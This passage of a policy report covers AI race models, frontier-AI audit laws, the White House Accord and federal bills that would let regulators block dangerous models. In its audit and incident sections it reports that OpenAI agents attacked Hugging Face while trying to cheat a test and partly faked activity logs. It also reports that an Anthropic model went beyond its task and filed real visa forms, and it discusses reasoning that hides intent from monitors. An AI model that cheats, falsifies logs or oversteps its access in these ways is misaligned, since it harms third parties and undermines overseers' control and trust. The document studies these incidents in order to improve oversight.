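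With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 80%. At that level, the runner-up's payoff is 0.1 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader worked at a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up could overtake by working at just under 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would get by holding back. A lead of 0.3 allows safety of 0.6, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety. Lower enmity also allows more safety. With enmity of 0.25, a lead of 0.1 allows safety of 0.4.

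A merger can increase the lead. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with enmity still at 0.5. If the top two merge and are together as capable as the stronger one, their lead over the next rival is 0.3 instead of 0.1. Safety rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the probability of disaster falls from 80% to 40%. But if the third team's capability were 0.78, the merger would raise safety only to 0.24. A government that merged the leading American companies would therefore gain little if a foreign competitor were close behind, and even less if that competitor especially hated to lose. *The IAEA Solution* describes an alternative to merging, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

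### When ignorance is safer

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. They assume that capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in ability matter much more than anything a team can gain by dropping precautions. For two teams and enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

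| Maximum capability µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Having no information is always safest, because a team that can't tell where it stands has less reason to gamble. Under private information, weak teams gamble, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak, whereas under public information it is greatest when the top two are close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance that the top two are close, so in this example public information becomes more dangerous than private information once µ passes about 1.7.

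According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more the teams know. That is too strong. The paper's own formulas show that when enmity is moderate and cutting corners can decide the race, telling every team everything (public information) is safer than leaving each team to guess about the others (private information). The safest situation, in which teams have no information, is also no longer available. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the practical choice is between private and public information.

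Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. When µ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 0% to 60% with no information, from 56% to 72% with private information and from 42% to 67% with public information. Under private information, however, adding teams lowers the risk when µ is large, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. When µ is 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

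### When the better team can lose

In Armstrong's model, the competitor with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing for a military technology, where a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. The size of the advantage depends on the "decisiveness" of the race, m. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e, the same result as before.

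Revealing capabilities then leads states that discover they are far apart to compete less, but leads states that discover they are close to cut back sharply on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, public information becomes riskier at an m of 6, where a score lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below that value, even closely matched rivals gain too little from neglecting safety, and the main benefit of disclosure is that it stops weak states from taking risks out of ignorance.

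They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Reliable information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect, because it showed that the two countries were close. President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had given low priority. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they don't test it, because many other things drove Cold War policy.

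Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, or when the new technology improves on an existing one. At the time, they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. A government that expects superintelligence within a few years, from improved versions of current AI systems, should assume a more decisive race. Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, it should therefore be more wary of publicising who is ahead and by how much.

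### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether a rational state would enter a race for superintelligence. They grant two assumptions that advocates of an American race make: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They then argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating.

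If a rival expected American superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear weapons, it would have reason to attack data centres and chip plants before the project was finished. It might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had advanced or thought it could still win. The first reason contradicts the assumption that governments are informed, and the second is doubtful because a project of this size would be hard to hide. The third requires a close race, which in Armstrong's model means that D is small and the winner can take few precautions. A large lead would allow more precautions but give the rival more reason to strike.

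The other two dangers arise even without a war. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too fast for other states to catch up, and that speed would also leave little time to work out how to control it. If people did control it, they would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

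Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they believe that verification need not be perfect. But the threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. If that were 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back.

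Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to threaten a state's security. This problem is worst when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy, so Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on AI in general would fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nobody would depend on it before it existed. States could also keep these data centres apart from the ones that run their military AI, so that inspectors would learn little beyond whether a state was complying.

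This argument is less convincing in late 2026 than it was in 2024. AI companies also use the coding agents they sell to do part of their own research, and a satellite can't tell whether a data centre is serving customers or training a successor model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could train superintelligence across many sites or with much less computing power.

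Others reject the trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In that model, states care about their capability relative to their rival's and fear imminent defeat more than a later loss of control. The two views differ on whether a government would still prefer to race if it knew its rival would hold back.

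*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that whether firms can sustain restraint depends on how dangerous the technology is. It models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster rises as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, the firms can't sustain restraint. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint can be stable, as in a trust dilemma. When the danger is high, restraint is still stable but unconditional racing is not. Two governments that disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about which of these cases applies to them.

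Even a government that takes the danger seriously may decide to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, an outcome just as bad as losing control. A state concerned only with its survival would then build it. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race but does not settle what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race.

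### Disclosing a lead and disclosing safety practice

All the information in Armstrong's model is about capability, or how far ahead each team is. Disclosing how safely a team works can have different effects. In the earlier example, the lead was 0.1, enmity was 0.5 and the chance of disaster was 80%. If the leader could irreversibly commit to complete safety, and the runner-up could see that it had, the runner-up would need to cut its own safety only to just under 0.9 to win. The probability of disaster would then fall to about 10%. The leader would lose the race, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.45. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their payoffs.

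The commitment has to be binding. If the leader could later drop its precautions, the runner-up would expect it to do so and cut its own further, and both would return to the original outcome. California lets a company weaken its published safety framework, so rivals can't rely on it.

Disclosure has another effect when companies can respond to each other over time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop scaling up a dangerous technology. If each sees immediately that the other has stopped, competition can push them only up to a certain point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues unaware. But when the firms only partly trust each other, finding out faster can lead each to wait for the other to stop first, and when trust is very low, neither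 stops.

Disclosing capability can help prevent a race if companies have agreed to limit their pace, though it can start one if they haven't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that breaks such an agreement can build a lead in secret until its rival finds out. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development and detection takes six months, the company gains a lead worth three months of work at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if detection is fast enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay.

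This gives a government reason to consider who receives each kind of information. Capability figures that go only to a regulator don't show rivals how close they are, provided nobody leaks them. The regulator could still announce whether each company was keeping to an agreed limit, which is what the others need to know. Publicly announcing every new capability, as Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2024, would inform voters better but could intensify a close race. Publishing safety practices carries less of this risk, although test results often reveal both capability and safety.

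### How well the models fit real companies

In Armstrong's model, each team makes a single choice, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real companies release many AI models and can change course between them. OpenAI paused training in September without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. A company can also cause harm before it wins, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that competitors take fewer precautions when the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, because a cautious competitor bears the whole loss of speed but gets only part of the benefit.

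The formula c − s also oversimplifies the trade-off between safety and speed. Some precautions make an AI system more reliable and easier to sell, which would make a race safer than the model implies. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that a race leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability, so even a team that wanted to be careful would know less about how to do it.

No one can measure the quantities in the formulas, either. Recent figures from METR and OpenAI give different impressions of how fast AI is improving, and there is no scale for measuring one company's lead over another as 0.1. Enmity probably varies between pairs of rivals, and executives disagree about the probability of disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be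 racing too.

There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent did. But the race was short and artificial, the risk fell only on the participant who took it, and these findings came from unplanned analyses. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Such statements are consistent with a trust dilemma, but they are easy to make when no agreement is on offer.

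The models can't estimate the probability of a real catastrophe. The 80% in the example above depends entirely on how much speed a team is assumed to gain by dropping its precautions. The models do show that neither transparency nor secrecy always makes a race safer. They give better support to the conditional advice that a government should be more careful about publicising capabilities when the leaders are close together, the race is decisive and they have no agreement to slow down.

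Most of these models also assume that what competitors learn about each other is true. Khrushchev's false boast about Soviet missiles helped start an American build-up that the Soviet Union then had to match. Under an agreement to slow down, an AI company would instead be tempted to understate its progress or exaggerate its precautions, so that it could benefit from its rivals' restraint without holding back itself. Its rivals would therefore have little reason to hold back unless someone outside the company could check its disclosures.

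## Outside audits: the Illinois law and the White House Accord

As the law firm Akerman points out, neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own safety framework. In an audit, someone outside the company does this. Suppose a company states in its framework that it monitors all the AI agents its researchers use. The public can't check that claim, but an auditor can pick 200 agent runs at random from the company's logs, check whether the monitoring system covered each one, and ask what staff did about any warnings.

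Even if the claim is true, the monitoring may not work. To test it, the auditor has to attack it, for example by trying to make an agent do something forbidden without setting off a warning. This takes access to the models and people who know how to break safeguards, while checking compliance mostly takes records and interviews. A law can require auditors to check compliance without requiring them to test safeguards.

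### What an auditor needs

An auditor of a frontier developer needs four things, and a company can withhold each of them without openly refusing an audit:

- Unreleased models. The auditor has to test the strongest models that the company uses for its own research. The company can offer the version it sells instead, allow only a few days, or fail to mention that a stronger model exists.
- Training records, which show what behaviour the company rewarded. The company can call them trade secrets and provide a summary.
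- Staff and logs. Engineers know where safeguards fail, and logs show what the models did. The company can have lawyers answer for the engineers, or supply logs for only part of the relevant period.
- Freedom to publish. The company can demand a right to redact as a condition of access, which may leave the auditor aware of a danger but unable to warn anyone.

Training records matter partly because a company may not know everything it did in training. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the text may stop revealing what the model is going to do. Many companies have said they will limit this kind of training, but several have reported doing some of it by accident. An auditor who could only question the company would not have learned of those accidents until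 the company noticed them.

METR ran into several of these obstacles when it assessed the risk of loss of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for its *Frontier Risk Report*. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by the METR employee who ran the process, every question needed an obvious connection to the risk that models would act against their developers' intentions. METR could ask whether any models were built to reason in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said no. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have revealed dangers that METR hadn't thought of. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about doors that might be unlocked.

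Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a few people at METR could see all the material. When they could discuss it with other researchers, new considerations came up, so the secrecy had weakened the analysis as well as delaying it. METR's first embedded exercise, in which an outsider works inside a company to test its defences, involved a single employee, who for three weeks could not tell even his own manager how it was going.

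Closer access has produced more important findings, such as that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration and that OpenAI's agents had partly faked activity logs. But both companies limited what METR could examine or publish, and a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can decline to invite it again.

Embedded evaluators who stayed longer could avoid some of these problems, because they could follow up on whatever they noticed instead of preparing every question in advance. They could also check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. It is unclear how far either company has carried this out. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic resembled an embedded evaluation, but METR published it on 5 November, so the work must have begun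 by 20 August, before Amodei's pledge.

### A duty in Illinois and a register in California

Illinois was the first American state to require such checks by law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, had sponsors from both parties and passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. Most of the act follows California's SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days to hire an auditor.

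According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), every year the auditor must judge whether the company has substantially complied with the act, assess its internal controls and governance, identify material deviations from the act's requirements, and recommend improvements where appropriate. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must give it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must also publish a high-level summary and a redacted version.

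The act deals with several ways to obstruct an auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the company must provide unredacted materials under security rules. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company beyond its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors need demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety. Penalties can reach $3 million per violation, according to Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

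The main weakness is that each company writes its own safety framework, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a feeble one. Cooley expects AI audits to require proof that safeguards are effective, but the tasks it lists from the act are mostly about compliance and governance. The rigor of the audits will depend largely on how thoroughly auditors think they must test a safeguard to "assess" it. Auditors would also be unsure which incidents count. The definition of a critical safety incident in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* includes the same evaluation exception that made it hard to say whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack.

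The act's focus on catastrophic risk also gives an auditor little reason to look for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve a particular person or group. The METR employee worries about these because governments and militaries may come to depend on AI systems. An auditor with full training records would be in a good position to find secret loyalties, so a legislature concerned about concentration of power could add this task with little extra effort.

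The audits are too infrequent for the pace of AI development. At the rate Anthropic finished unreleased models in 2026, one annual audit would cover nine of them. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, as some forecasters think possible, it would come before the first compulsory audit. Cooley advises companies to start preparing well before that audit, partly because audit-ready governance takes a long time to build. It also suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, because regulators and plaintiffs could use an auditor's findings against the companies. A company might be able to keep some of its most awkward safety discussions from the auditor by sending them through its lawyers.

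California has instead begun to decide who is qualified to audit AI systems. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Under an earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a state agency would designate auditors with demonstrated expertise, who could audit a model against state law or an "advanced safety standard". Audits against such a standard could fill the gap in the Illinois law, because a standard can require safeguards to work.

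State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's statement *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. But California still does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor, because legislators had cut that requirement from SB 53 a year earlier. The two states' approaches could work well together, since Illinois requires developers to buy audits and California's register could help Illinois officials tell whether the auditors are competent.

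### The White House Accord

Twenty days after Newsom signed those laws, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to technical systems in unintended ways.
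2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

On paper, auditors have a broader task under the Accord than under the Illinois law, because they check whether a company's controls work and not mainly whether it has complied with a law. The Accord also covers training, so companies can't meet it by examining only the models they release. Its weakness is enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, it carries no penalties and no federal agency oversees compliance. It sets no qualifications for auditors, no test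 of their independence and no methods for their work. Companies don't have to publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

A company that falsely claims to have passed could still face legal consequences, as California's suit over OpenAI's public assurances suggests. The text also says that writing the four steps into law "may make sense" over time, and Congress is already considering a bill with similar audit provisions.

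The administration and the signatories agreed on a timetable on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. The timetable, as CNA reports it, sets no date for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

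The signatories plan to meet regularly to write joint standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development. A statute or a government agency that set the standards would reduce the antitrust risk, because the companies would not have to agree on them among themselves.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
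|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year from January 2028 | No | Signatories have promised to by 31 December 2026 |
| Who can be an auditor? | Someone with proven expertise and no financial conflict | The state recognises and registers auditors | Not specified |
| What does the auditor assess? | Compliance with the act, internal controls and governance | Compliance with state law | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work |
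| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $3 million per violation | None, because there is no duty | None |

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is responsible for putting the Accord into practice. Clayton also runs its working group on the Accord with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

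Its first case, described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), involved Anthropic. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Between May and August, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October. In response, the task force told all AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

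At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Clayton went further in a television interview on 17 October, saying that companies are responsible if their products hack a website. According to MeriTalk (2026), he gave the visa applications as an example of why the task force is considering mandatory reporting.

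The task force has 120 days to make recommendations. MeriTalk assumes the period runs from Trump's announcement on 4 October, so that it ends on 1 February 2027. Stan counts from the adoption of the charter, which gives 12 February. Both dates fall just after the companies' own deadline for minimum standards.

Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone shares a factual record, and a federal reporting system could provide one. Judging by the visa applications, it would also cover less serious incidents than the state laws do. But companies can report only what they notice, and the government can't easily tell when they report late. An auditor who sampled a company's test logs every month might have found the visa applications before there were 20 of them.

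The Justice Department could give companies another reason to take audits seriously. On 5 November it announced its own task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's group. The task force's work includes developing guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. If prosecutors were more lenient with companies that had commissioned rigorous audits, the voluntary Accord would gain some legal weight. But the department is also supposed to promote AI innovation without burdensome regulation, so the guidance could equally be mild.

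### Lessons from financial audit

Critics of AI audits mainly object that companies would pay their own auditors, that too few people are qualified, and that nobody has agreed on a standard. Financial auditors have faced versions of all three objections.

American companies have long hired and paid the firms that audit their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt the following year. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, had independent directors choose the auditor instead of managers, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Illinois's rule on financial interests is a version of the first reform. The Accord comes close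 to the second by having the auditor report to an independent board committee, but the committee does not choose the auditor. Neither creates a body to inspect auditors, though California's register could develop into one.

A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there usually chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Illinois could copy the design by collecting fees from developers and assigning auditors itself. Checking an AI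 auditor's work would be harder, however, because pollution is much easier to measure than the risk of losing control of a model.

The shortage of qualified people is more serious in the short term. METR's study of one company took 11 weeks, and it mainly covered the speed of research. A team working at that pace could examine four companies a year. AI companies also compete for the same experts. But only a handful of companies are large enough for the Illinois law to cover, so a few good teams might be enough. The state could then become too dependent on those teams. Four firms audit most of the world's largest companies, and regulators have been wary of punishing any of them so severely that it closes, as Andersen did. A state with only two competent AI auditors would have the same difficulty punishing either of them.

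Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model is safe. The METR employee thinks even "nascent" is a generous description of the science of alignment. Financial auditors did not start with good standards either. Congress began to require audited accounts in 1933. Five years later, roughly a fifth of the assets of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, turned out not to exist, including stock supposedly held in its warehouses. The auditors had examined the paperwork without visiting the warehouses, as professional standards then allowed. The next year, the profession began requiring auditors to inspect stock and confirm debts with the customers who owed them.

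The case supports starting audits before the standards are complete, since auditors learned what to check partly by missing things. It is also a reason to distrust questionnaires, which resemble the paperwork at McKesson & Robbins. But the profession improved after a fraud that investors could survive, whereas AI auditors may not get a second chance after missing a model that can escape control. They would need to look for their own failures deliberately, for example by hiding a known fault in a test model and seeing whether an audit finds it.

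Financial audits also have power because others act on them. If an auditor refuses to approve a company's accounts, lenders may call in their loans and a stock exchange may suspend its shares. Safety audits could have some of this effect on Anthropic once it sells shares to the public, since investors would see the published summary. But if an auditor in Illinois concluded that a developer was about to lose control of a model, the company would have 30 days to hand over the report, and the act would not empower the officials who received it to stop the training.

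## Bills that would let Washington block a model, and their political support

Congress has never passed a law on frontier AI, so a federal official who wanted to stop a dangerous model would have to use powers written for other purposes. In 2026, members of both parties and Anthropic proposed to change that. The first major proposal relied on disclosure and audits. Most of the later ones include the power to block a model, but they differ on who should hold that power, how great the danger must be before it can be used, and whether a company should need permission before it releases a model.

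### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and report accidents. Licensed auditors would check these developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) would require the auditors to judge both whether a company complies and whether its safeguards are adequate. That would fill the main gap in the Illinois law, but officials still couldn't block a model.

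Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The safety part became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). It combines disclosure and audits with emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

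1. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed evaluator. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against smaller frontier developers.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order lasts at most 45 days.
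3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on the facts at that time.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the court finds it arbitrary or unlawful, or suspends it.

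A company that disobeyed an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed one could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by retraining the model under another name.

Courts can hear only constitutional challenges until there is a final order, so the Secretary could stop a model for 45 days on evidence that no judge had examined. Anthropic finished an unreleased model about every 40 days in 2026. At that rate, a mistaken order could set a company back a whole generation of progress. The bill does make favouritism harder to hide, because the Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days and publish the final ones.

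Emergency orders would also be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit protects companies less than it seems to, because the president appoints the Secretary and can dismiss one who refuses to act, and another agency could justify an order on other grounds, such as espionage.

### The other proposals

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The department could seek one only if there was a foreseeable danger that the model would soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack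 or the model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from a hostile administration. Anthropic has reason to want that protection, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February.

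Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not published a text or settled how far the power to block models would extend, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

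Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed a National AI Charter framework that would require AI companies to hold federal charters, renewed every 10 years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Developers of high-risk systems would have to demonstrate in isolated government facilities that the systems are safe and get approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Federal inspectors could also order a shutdown. The framework is not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

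| Proposal | Who can stop a model | On what trigger | At what stage | Role of the courts | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Nobody (disclosure and audit only) | None | None | None over blocking | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use or release | Review after a final order | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
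| Senate draft | Federal government | Model judged unsafe | Before release | Company can challenge the decision | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Before or after release | Judge must approve first | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
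| Jayapal's framework | Federal authority and inspectors | No approval, or an inspector's order | Before or after release | Not settled | Lets states be stricter |

Two other bills show that the idea has supporters in both parties. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Democratic Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown once a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order would come too late if the first such incident left nobody able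 to shut the system down.

### Testing the trigger

If Anthropic's draft had been law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the break-in would have met the requirement on cause in two ways, as a cyberattack and as a model escaping its developer's control. The actual harm was far too small to qualify. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the trigger concerns the risk of future harm, so Commerce could have argued that the same models might soon do something much worse, for example to a hospital network. OpenAI would have answered that it had contained the agents and that they had been trying to cheat on a test, not to cause damage. A judge would probably have sided with OpenAI unless evaluators could show that the models could carry out a far more destructive attack.

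Commerce would also have been late, because OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were responsible. Anthropic's draft gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but that period starts only when they identify it.

The case would also depend on how probable the harm has to be, and neither Baker Botts nor press accounts of the draft mention a required probability. If a judge required the harm to be more likely than not, Commerce could block a model with a 60% chance of seriously injuring 60 people but not one with a 5% chance of killing a million, even though the expected number of victims is 36 for the first model and 50,000 for the second. A law against catastrophes should therefore accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater.

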